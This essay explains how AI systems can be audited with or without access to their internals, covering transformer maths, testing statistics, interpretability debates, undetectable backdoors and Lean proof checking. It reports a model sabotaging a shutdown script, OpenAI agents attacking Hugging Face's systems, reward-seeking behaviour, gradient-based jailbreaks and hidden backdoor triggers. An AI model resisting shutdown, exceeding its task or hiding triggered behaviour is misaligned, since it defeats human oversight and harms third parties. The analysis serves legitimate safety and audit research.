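# Must Humans Understand the Internals of AI Systems to Audit or Resist Them?

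## What there is to understand inside an AI system

The chatbots and AI agents in wide use today are built on language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text. Conventional software behaves as it does because a person programmed it that way. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because somebody wrote that feature. But when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody knows at a precise level why it used certain words rather than others. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research says that making such systems is less like designing specific behaviours and more like growing them.

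People have to check AI systems and sometimes defend themselves against them. Whether this requires understanding the internals depends first on what the internals are. They include the code that trains and runs a model, the mathematics it carries out, and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. People understand some of these much better than others.

### Code, mathematics and learned weights

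Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026, contains everything needed to train and run a small GPT (the type of model behind ChatGPT) in 200 lines of plain Python. The software behind a commercial model is far longer because it has to spread the work over thousands of processors and serve millions of users, but Karpathy says none of the additions changes the core algorithm. Programmers wrote this kind of code or, more recently, at least approved it. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Whether a person or an AI wrote it, it is ordinary source code that an engineer can read.

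The mathematics is textbook material. Most of it consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of numbers (matrices). The operation that sets apart the transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, is attention, which combines information from different places in a text. Joseph (2026), in *MiniGPT*, gives a formula for it that breaks into two steps. The model first computes a table of scores,

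$$S=\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M$$

and then uses the scores to decide how much to take from each place:

$$\text{output}=\operatorname{softmax}(S)\,V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables that the model computes from the text, $d$ is the length of their rows, and $M$ is a mask that blocks out all text after the current position. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to one.

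Training uses gradient descent, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write as

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss (a measure of how bad the model's predictions are), and $\eta$ for the step size. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Karpathy's toy example has two numbers, $a=2$ and $b=3$, and a "loss" of $ab+a$, which equals 8. A small increase in $a$ raises the loss by four times that increase, and a small increase in $b$ raises it by twice that increase. Moving each number the other way by a hundredth of its rate, to 1.96 and 2.98, lowers the loss to about 7.80. Training repeats this with every weight at once; microgpt does it 1,000 times, with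 a refinement called Adam.

All this can be taught. Joseph rebuilt the whole procedure in a single notebook and trained a model of 10.77 million weights that writes recognisably Shakespearean dialogue. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a classroom tool that lets learners train a small transformer in a web browser on an ordinary student laptop.

The weights start out as random numbers that training then adjusts, so nobody writes them. There are 4,192 in microgpt and hundreds of billions in a large commercial model. Karpathy trained microgpt on some 32,000 first names, so it makes up names such as "kamon" and "vialan". Given a file of city names instead, it would make up city names, with no other change to the code. Someone who understood all 200 lines of the code could not tell from them whether a given copy had learned first names or city names.

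### The name "emma" in a small transformer

Karpathy's model is small enough to follow by hand. It reads and writes one character at a time, and its vocabulary has 27 tokens, or units of text: the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. Commercial models have around 100,000 tokens, many of them whole words. Suppose Karpathy's model has processed the start marker, "e", "m" and "m", and must now predict the next character.

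The program looks up the row for "m" in a table of weights, which yields 16 numbers, and adds 16 more from a table of positions, so the sums reflect both the letter and its place in the name. These 16 sums are activations. After rescaling them, the program multiplies them by three other matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. Loosely, a query encodes what would be relevant at this position, a key encodes what a position contains, and a value is the information it passes on. The program compares the query at the second "m" with the keys of all four characters so far to get four scores, turns the scores into shares with softmax, and mixes the four values in those proportions. If the shares were 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, most of the mix would come from the "e". Four "heads" do this side by side, each on its own slice of the numbers.

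The program then multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the 16 numbers it had before. A block called a multilayer perceptron expands this list to 64 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, shrinks the list back to 16 and adds the result to the 16 numbers that entered the block. A last matrix converts the sum into 27 scores, one per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave "a". An untrained model gives every token about one chance in 27, so its loss is about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the average loss is about 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of 9% for the right character.

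Whatever stays fixed from one name to the next in this account is a weight, and whatever the program computes afresh for "emma" is an activation. (The shares in the attention step are activations too, although the literature confusingly calls them attention weights.)

Karpathy suggests that at the second "m" the model might learn a query that picks out recent vowels, in which case the "e" would get a large share of the attention. The program doesn't mention vowels, and its code would be identical if the head tracked double letters or did something that has no name. Somebody has to examine the trained numbers to find out what the head does.

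### Visible numbers, obscure workings

A large model has much the same layout as microgpt, but with a hundred or more layers instead of one and lists of over 10,000 numbers instead of 16. Its developer can see all of it. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding models to complexity rather than opacity. They argue that a mathematical theory of training is on its way, but call present understanding primitive. The theory they hope for would mostly describe aggregate statistics. It would be a great advance for engineering, but it would not let an auditor determine whether a particular model contains a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that only a secret trigger in the input brings out.

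Researchers understand the code and mathematics of transformer language models, but Sean Trott argues in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that the mechanisms the models learn are not well understood. Some researchers think the mystery is overblown, and Trott recounts that a reviewer faulted one of his manuscripts because the field already knows, more or less, how these models work. Developers agree with Trott. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company does not understand how its models do most of the things they do.

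OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) shows what understanding a model's internals can look like. The company trained small transformers while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, which left few connections to trace. In one of them, the researchers isolated the part that closes a quotation in Python code, where a string that opens with a single quote must end with one. Two neurons in the first layer detect a quotation mark and distinguish single from double. In a later layer, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. This fragment still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the fragment's few connections. This is about as well as anyone understands a model's weights, and it covers a trivial skill in a model built to be easy to interpret. Large parts of these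 small models remain unexplained. Leo Gao and colleagues write in the accompanying paper that the weights and activations of ordinary transformers are not directly comprehensible.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, for both engineering and science. Decompilers do a related job for conventional software by turning compiled machine code back into something like source code. Analysts use them when they have to study malware or find vulnerabilities without the original source, as Shimane, Yoda and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026). The analogy is limited because a programmer wrote the names and comments that compiling discards, but no one wrote source text for a trained model's behaviour.

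### Levels of access

The developer usually decides how much of this an outsider may examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the following kinds of access, illustrated here with Karpathy's name generator.

| Access | What the auditor can do or see | With the name generator |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and observe outputs | Request names and read them |
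| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | See the 27 probabilities behind each letter |
| White-box | See all weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further | Inspect or alter any of the 4,192 weights |
| Outside-the-box | See material on how the system was made and how it is used: data, source code, documentation, internal test results | See the list of names and the 200-line program |

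Source code, which many people would picture first when they hear of looking inside an AI system, falls under outside-the-box access.

Other papers define the levels of access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) both count training data as part of white-box access. In the second paper, a grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and action records of a deployed system but sees nothing of the model itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to a model from information about it, and treats the time an evaluator gets as a further variable.

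Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and rerun the components it controls. The company that made the model can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator with black-box access has to infer the cause from experiments on a substitute model, so it can't be as confident in its conclusion.

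### Auditing and resisting

An audit is an investigation of whether a system behaves as its maker claims or as the law requires. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) add that it should be systematic and independent. They cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in COMPAS, a program the US justice system uses to predict reoffending. They also separate auditability from explainability. They argue that auditors can evaluate a system that is not explainable if they have resources such as documentation, logs and traceable data, but they also list the lack of explainability among the significant barriers to auditing.

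Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" more narrowly, as rigorous third-party checking based on deep, secure access to non-public information. That definition suits a proposal for inspecting the leading developers. Applied to auditing in general, it would settle much of the dispute by definition, because a black-box investigation would not count as an audit no matter how much it revealed.

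Resisting AI can mean defending oneself against people who misuse it for cyberattacks, fraud or large-scale disinformation, which are among the examples in Brundage and colleagues' glossary. It can also mean contesting a system that somebody uses on you, such as one that turns down your loan application. Casper and colleagues point out that people in the European Union whom an automated decision has harmed may have a right to an explanation, and that the explanation may entitle them to a remedy. The two groups differ in what they could hope to inspect, because a rejected applicant at least knows whose system to ask about, while the victim of an AI-assisted break-in may never learn which model the attacker used.

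### Three claims in one question

To say that humans must understand the internals of AI systems in order to audit them is to make up to three claims:

1. Auditors need access to the internals.
2. Auditors need tools that read the internals.
3. A person must understand what the tools find.

Some audits require access to a model's weights but no understanding of them. For example, an auditor can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) to find out whether it has dormant harmful capabilities. Casper and colleagues count this among the chief advantages of white-box access. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so black-box access is not enough. But no person or program has to interpret the weights, because the evidence is how the altered model behaves.

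A tool can also read material that no person reads. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where material is too sensitive to hand over, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors only a summary or result. If the material were weights and activations, the audit would depend on reading the internals, but no human would read them. Investigators have already had to work in roughly this way with other kinds of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents whose task was a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Axios reports that the outside investigators faced so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". That unreliability is the weak point of the arrangement, because auditors who do not understand the material themselves need some other reason to believe the agents' analysis.

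The third claim is also easy to confuse with a demand for technical education. *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a course lab built around microgpt, is based on the view that people must understand AI systems from first principles before they can begin to audit them. Its students take apart the code and the mathematics, but they could master both without knowing what the weights of a particular commercial model do. An auditor could also follow OpenAI's account of the quotation-mark circuit without being able to program gradient descent.

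## Arguments for and against testing from the outside alone

An auditor with only black-box access has to judge a system by its answers. Critics think auditors can learn too little from the answers, and defenders reply that the answers are what affect people. Some of this dispute is arithmetic, which both sides have to accept.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose an auditor sends a system $n$ test inputs, chosen independently from the kind of input it will meet in use, and sees no failures. If the system fails at a rate $p$, a clean run has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

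$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero failures in $n$ tests therefore bounds the failure rate at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A system that failed more often than that would come through clean less than one time in twenty. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software agents that learn by trial and error, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, where about 45 clean trials are enough to put the failure rate below 5%.

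Ten thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. For a tool that a small firm uses fifty times a day, that means at most one failure every two months or so. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate. For a chatbot with 100 million uses a day, the same rate would allow up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these tests. Lowering the ceiling to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure, which is three days of the chatbot's entire traffic, and a person or program would have to check every answer.

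Such tests still have value, because even an ordinary benchmark can provide considerable evidence about common failures, though almost none about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean run on 520 harmful prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, should shift an auditor's belief between two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the clean run favours the safer hypothesis by almost 14 to 1. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1, and at 1 in 100,000 the clean run is practically no evidence.

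Testers can also strengthen their evidence by attacking the model instead of running more prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt favours safety by 9 to 1. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. An attack that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often is useless for telling them apart, however high its success rate.

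All of this assumes that the auditor knows $n$. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report results of zero or near zero. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. An auditor can't simply use either count in the formula as the number of independent trials. A "0%" reported without a count doesn't even establish that there were no failures, since the developer may have rounded.

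Auditors can sometimes estimate risks below the $3/n$ limit by measuring near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have had a small probability of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured such probabilities and extrapolated from the highest ones to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the experiments relied on the model's output probabilities, which would count as grey-box access. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, whereas real users' queries may differ from the ones an auditor tests.

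### Snow, triggers and other things the tests miss

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A buyer in a snowy region drives through snow on nearly every trip. If the car completes 10,000 test drives without a failure, but only ten were in snow, those ten bound its failure rate in snow at about 26%, and the other 9,990 don't tighten that bound.

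The car's makers could at least have thought of snow. A backdoor is worse because its trigger can be anything. If each test has a chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting the trigger, Srivastava shows that an auditor needs at least

$$m\geq\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

random tests to hit it once with probability $1-\eta$. For 95% this is about $3/\varepsilon$, which is the earlier bound read backwards. Now suppose the trigger is one particular phrase of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $100{,}000^5=10^{25}$ possible phrases, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 300 million years. An auditor who packed a thousand phrases into every prompt would still need 300,000 years. An attacker might well prefer a phrase that passes for normal text, which would narrow the search, but the attacker gets to choose the phrase and the auditor has to guess it.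 Someone who knows it can set off the behaviour at the first attempt, so a failure rate of practically zero in testing is compatible with a rate of 100% in the wrong hands.

Srivastava also proves that internal access can get around the problem under certain conditions. If a probe (a small program that reads activations) can detect the trigger condition better than chance, the number of samples needed depends on how good the probe is, not on how rare the trigger was in testing. However, the white-box evaluator in this proof may draw samples from deployment, but the black-box evaluators may not. Part of the advantage therefore comes from seeing how people use the system, which doesn't require access to the weights.

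### Casper and O'Neil on black-box audits

Casper and colleagues list five shortcomings of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, who does such audits at her own company, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She calls all five wrong, but she accepts the facts behind three of them and denies only that those facts are an auditor's problem.

Casper and colleagues first object that a system has far too many possible inputs to try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess. She uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. For the decisions on record, this is better than any sample of test inputs because the data show what the system did in use. But it requires more than black-box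 access as Casper and colleagues define it, since someone who can only query a lender's model can't see the lender's files on past applicants. O'Neil gets such records from a willing client or through a regulator that insists, which makes them a form of outside-the-box access.

A second complaint is that black-box auditors cannot study a system's parts separately, such as a filter that blocks bad answers and the model behind it. O'Neil agrees, but says an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. If an algorithm treats Black patients badly, the auditor's job is done once the audit shows it. Critics also complain that black-box audits offer little help with repairs. O'Neil replies that repairs are not the auditor's job either, because an auditor who also sold them would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. This is a fair point about professional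 roles, but it is weaker when the system is safe only because of the filter. If the filter later fails, or a thief copies the model without it, the clean audit no longer applies.

The two sides nearly agree about explanations. Casper and colleagues report that black-box explanation methods often mislead, and that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and would rather test for harm. Such testing is enough for an auditor who is looking for harm, but it doesn't provide an explanation to a rejected loan applicant who has a legal right to one.

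The remaining complaint is that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the system's answers to pass it, though testing on real records makes it harder to rig the answers in advance. O'Neil says she doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of such tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with three researchers among Casper's co-authors, argues instead in its summary of the paper that good behaviour is more reassuring when the auditor also knows that there are sound reasons behind it.

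A model's reasons for its decisions matter when future cases may differ from past ones. A lending model might have two biases that cancel out among this year's applicants. It would pass every test on this year's records, then discriminate next year when the mix of applicants changed. O'Neil answers this in a comment under her post, where she writes that even a system you think you understand needs constant monitoring, "because things change in weird ways". Monitoring would catch the lending model after it had harmed some people, and a regulator could then order compensation.

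O'Neil's method therefore suits systems that make many similar decisions about identifiable people, such as lending, hiring or the allocation of medical care, where harm happens often enough to measure and can be put right. Even there the records have gaps, since a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Casper and colleagues' criticisms have more force when the system is a general-purpose model that accepts any text, especially a new one with no history, and when attackers are looking for its weak points and a single failure could be a disaster. A regulator would not want to wait until such a model had helped people make weapons to measure how often it does so.

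Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access makes for better tests of models like these. An attack program can use gradients to calculate which small change to an input would push the model towards failure, while a black-box search has to find such changes by trial and error. This works best on images and is harder with text, which changes in whole tokens, but such programs still find strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think of. They can also attack the activations directly to find failures that are hard to reach through the input. An outsider can get some of this benefit by computing an attack on an openly available model and trying it on a closed one, which worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. As with fine-tuning, none of this requires understanding the weights.

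Casper and colleagues go further in an example about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to its user. Black-box testers can only collect examples in which a model treats conservatives and liberals alike. Casper and colleagues argue that there would be stronger evidence against political pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user it was talking to. The logic is sound, but few capable models could pass this test, because a model that can repeat the user's stated politics when asked must carry that information somewhere, whether or not it panders. The auditor then has to find out what the model does with the information, which requires either a good behavioural test or a real understanding of the mechanism.

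### Whether the inside is more reliable

Amodei makes the best-known case for examining a model's internals in his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He says auditors can look for deception by talking to a model, but a deceptive model's answers can't be trusted. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, and he bets strongly that it will exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

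Amodei also argues that training rewards a model for appearing well-behaved, so good behaviour afterwards is weak evidence that it actually is. Interpretability could serve as a separate check, like an exam whose questions the student has not seen. He warns developers against training models on what interpretability tools find, or even consulting the tools too often while adjusting the training, because the check would gradually lose its independence.

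Amodei is right that observing a model's behaviour cannot distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only while someone is watching. That is a reason not to rely on behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect internal tools to be reliable. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, doubts that they will be. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he saw interpretability as one useful tool among several. He said that no field of safety research should be expected to provide confidence that a model is not deceptive. Wiblin pointed out that if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda recommends layering imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses.

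He also described a case in which researchers had planned to use interpretability tools but never needed them, because the simplest method was enough. A model working through ten maths problems interfered with a script that would have shut it down, even when its instructions told it to permit the shutdown, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Nanda's colleague read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and found that it seemed to treat finishing the problems as its real task. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero.

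Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had made a more sweeping attack in 2023, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He criticises the plan to list every feature (roughly, every concept) that a model represents and check the list for dangerous ones. He asks whether a feature that responds to pictures of guns shows that a system is dangerous or only that it can recognise a gun. He thinks danger lies in high-level abilities and in how a system interacts with the world. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when it is inspected, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for finding itself in a jungle. Segerie guesses that if a company ever announced that it had caught a model deceiving, it would probably have done so by ordinary prompting. But Hubinger's point is also a problem for black-box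 auditors, who would have to think of the situation in which the model would deceive, simulate it convincingly and hope that the model took it for real.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out nearly all of that detail, starting with the unusual cases, where the risks often are. They also cite interpretability's poor track record, including Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been its leading method.

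I think the compression argument gives us reason to doubt that humans can understand a whole model, but it proves less about audits than it may seem to.

An auditor rarely needs a summary of the whole model. They may only need to know whether it uses the applicant's race, and the answer may be short even if the model is too complex to summarise. Hendrycks and Hiscott dispute the idea that a person must understand the mechanism neuron by neuron, but they don't reject white-box access. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest.

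Work from 2026 has changed what people emphasise more than it has changed their positions. Kaur accepts the recent criticisms of safety benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that benchmarks are nearly worthless. Apollo Research, which in 2024 called interpretability-based evaluation a core part of its vision, argued in July 2026 that outsiders should routinely assess training runs, and so see how a model is made. In the same month it asked whether visible misbehaviour had declined because models were becoming aligned or just better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. It found that commercial developers' reinforcement learning (training by reward) increases this reward-seeking, which lends some support to Amodei's worry about behavioural evidence.

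### The comparison with trusting people

We trust doctors, pilots and accountants without examining their brains. We ask them for reasons, challenge them and check whether their answers stay consistent. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematical geneticist Simon Myers propose treating AI systems the same way, both before release and throughout their use.

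Chater and Myers raise two objections themselves. We can assume that other people's goals and experiences are roughly like our own because we share a biology and a history, but this assumption is far less secure with an AI system. A model's justification also may have no reliable connection with the computation behind its answer. But people often invent their justifications after the fact too, and Chater and Myers say that human dealings work because we test what people tell us. Nanda gives Wiblin an example of such testing on a model. Researchers asked models which of two chemical elements had the larger atomic number, then asked again with the order reversed. This consistency check was enough to expose bad reasoning in some models, which gave contradictory answers, each with a plausible chain of thought that never mentioned the order.

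Models are in one respect easier to question than people, because an auditor can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing one word each time, and the model need not remember the earlier attempts. But Chater and Myers concede that a sufficiently capable system could pass all their checks while deliberately deceiving its questioners, as a good con artist can.

Trust in people also rests on more than conversation. A bank limits what a new cashier can do, keeps records and can call the police. Unlike a cashier's dishonesty, which is confined to one branch, a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy. The comparison still shows that we can reasonably rely on a system without understanding its internals, but it suggests that we should do so only with limits on the damage the system can cause. Those limits have to work even if questioning misses a problem.

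### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Inspection also has a mathematical limit, with or without access to the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few insignificant digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

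Both parts of their theorem rest on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems computers cannot feasibly solve. For black-box access, they prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any model, and that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. More testing would therefore not help the bank. This part of the theorem covers only people who send queries, so an inspector who could read the model's code or weights might still find the backdoor.

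The result for white-box access is narrower and covers only certain simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in these models that no efficient program can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. A human expert who understood the internals would do no better, because the altered model looks just like an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted source has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Later theory, including *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), studies white-box undetectability in deeper networks.

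White-box inspection can still be useful despite the theorem, which proves only that some backdoors can escape every feasible inspection. The theorem also concerns a trainer who hides something on purpose, and leaves open whether a bad tendency that arises by accident in training would be equally well hidden. Whether a defender can find a backdoor also depends on how the attacker planted it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. A defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the training procedure that taught the model to recognise the trigger, and so recover the rule. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. However, the defender still needs examples of the trigger, which access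 to the weights doesn't guarantee.

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each application before the model processes it, which can disrupt the tiny alterations that the backdoor depends on. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the alterations are, and a trainer who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. They also suggest requiring the trainer to prove that it followed the agreed procedure, including when choosing random numbers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later proved, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), that defenders can remove some backdoors without detecting them, provided that the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Their methods need only black-box access, so in those cases the defender does not need the weights.

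## Checking proofs and code that nobody fully understands

A defence that removes a backdoor nobody has found is only as trustworthy as the proof that it works. Someone once had to follow a proof to vouch for it, but computers now check proofs that no person has read. Mathematics is therefore a good test of whether people can verify something without understanding it.

### How Lean checks a proof

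About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof so strictly that checking one takes no insight. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition of a proof as a list of formal statements $A_1,\ldots,A_n$ in which each $A_i$ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some $A_j$ and the statement $A_j\Rightarrow A_i$. A checker goes down the list and looks for each statement among the axioms, or for the two earlier entries that yield it, so it doesn't need to know what the statements are about.

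Lean, the proof checker that most AI systems for mathematics use, has a richer logic but works on the same principle. A person or an AI writes a statement in Lean's language and then a proof, usually using "tactics", which are small programs that fill in steps. *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture, explains that the tactics build a complete proof, which a program called the kernel then checks. Tactics can be complicated and unreliable, because the kernel rejects any proof with a step that breaks the rules. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but the gap shows up when somebody lists the axioms the theorem depends on.

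So a reader has to trust the kernel, which is small, but can ignore how the proof was produced. Kernels can have bugs, and in 2026 Lean's had one that could let it accept a false theorem. But Lean has several independent kernels, according to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a talk by its creator, Leonardo de Moura. A false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel is unlikely to pass the others.

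### The Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. On average, the model spent the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on each result. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of many of the proofs. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes as an iconic question about how hard it is to solve problems, even approximately.

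A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and constraints. Suppose each variable is a day of the week and each constraint fixes the gap between two of them, such as "y is three days after x". The game is called unique because once you choose x, only one y satisfies the constraint. If some choice of days satisfies every constraint, you can find it easily by guessing one day, following the constraints from variable to variable, and starting again with another day if you hit a contradiction. This method fails when even the best solution violates a few constraints.

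*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states the theorem with two error levels, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which can be any fixed numbers between 0 and ½. When both are 0.01, the theorem implies that if the variables can take enough different values, distinguishing puzzles in which at least 99% of the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which at most 1% can is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard problem with no known fast method.

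The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that no human seemed to have understood it, or almost any of the others. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra model for a reasonable statement of what one component did, and the model assembled it from claims all over the paper. She called the central construction "alien craziness". The Lean check does not depend on anyone reading or understanding the paper.

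Before AI, mathematicians already relied on proofs that no one fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills tens of thousands of pages by many authors. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the startup Axiom Math formalised the proof in 2026 and found 96 errors in 47 published papers. The errors were all minor and correctable, but careful human readers had missed them.

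### What people still have to read

Lean checks a proof of whatever statement it is given, so somebody has to make sure it is the statement people care about. Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove that statement, but one that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous because Lean will accept its proof.

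*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately proves a misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The misstated version uses this subtraction in place of an exact equation, so 3 + 3 counts as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 up. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it proves the statement in the file, though not Goldbach's conjecture.

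Buzzard says an expert can usually compare a formal statement with the original easily, but some statements rest on a great many definitions. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those for the "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. He also found that in around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed so.

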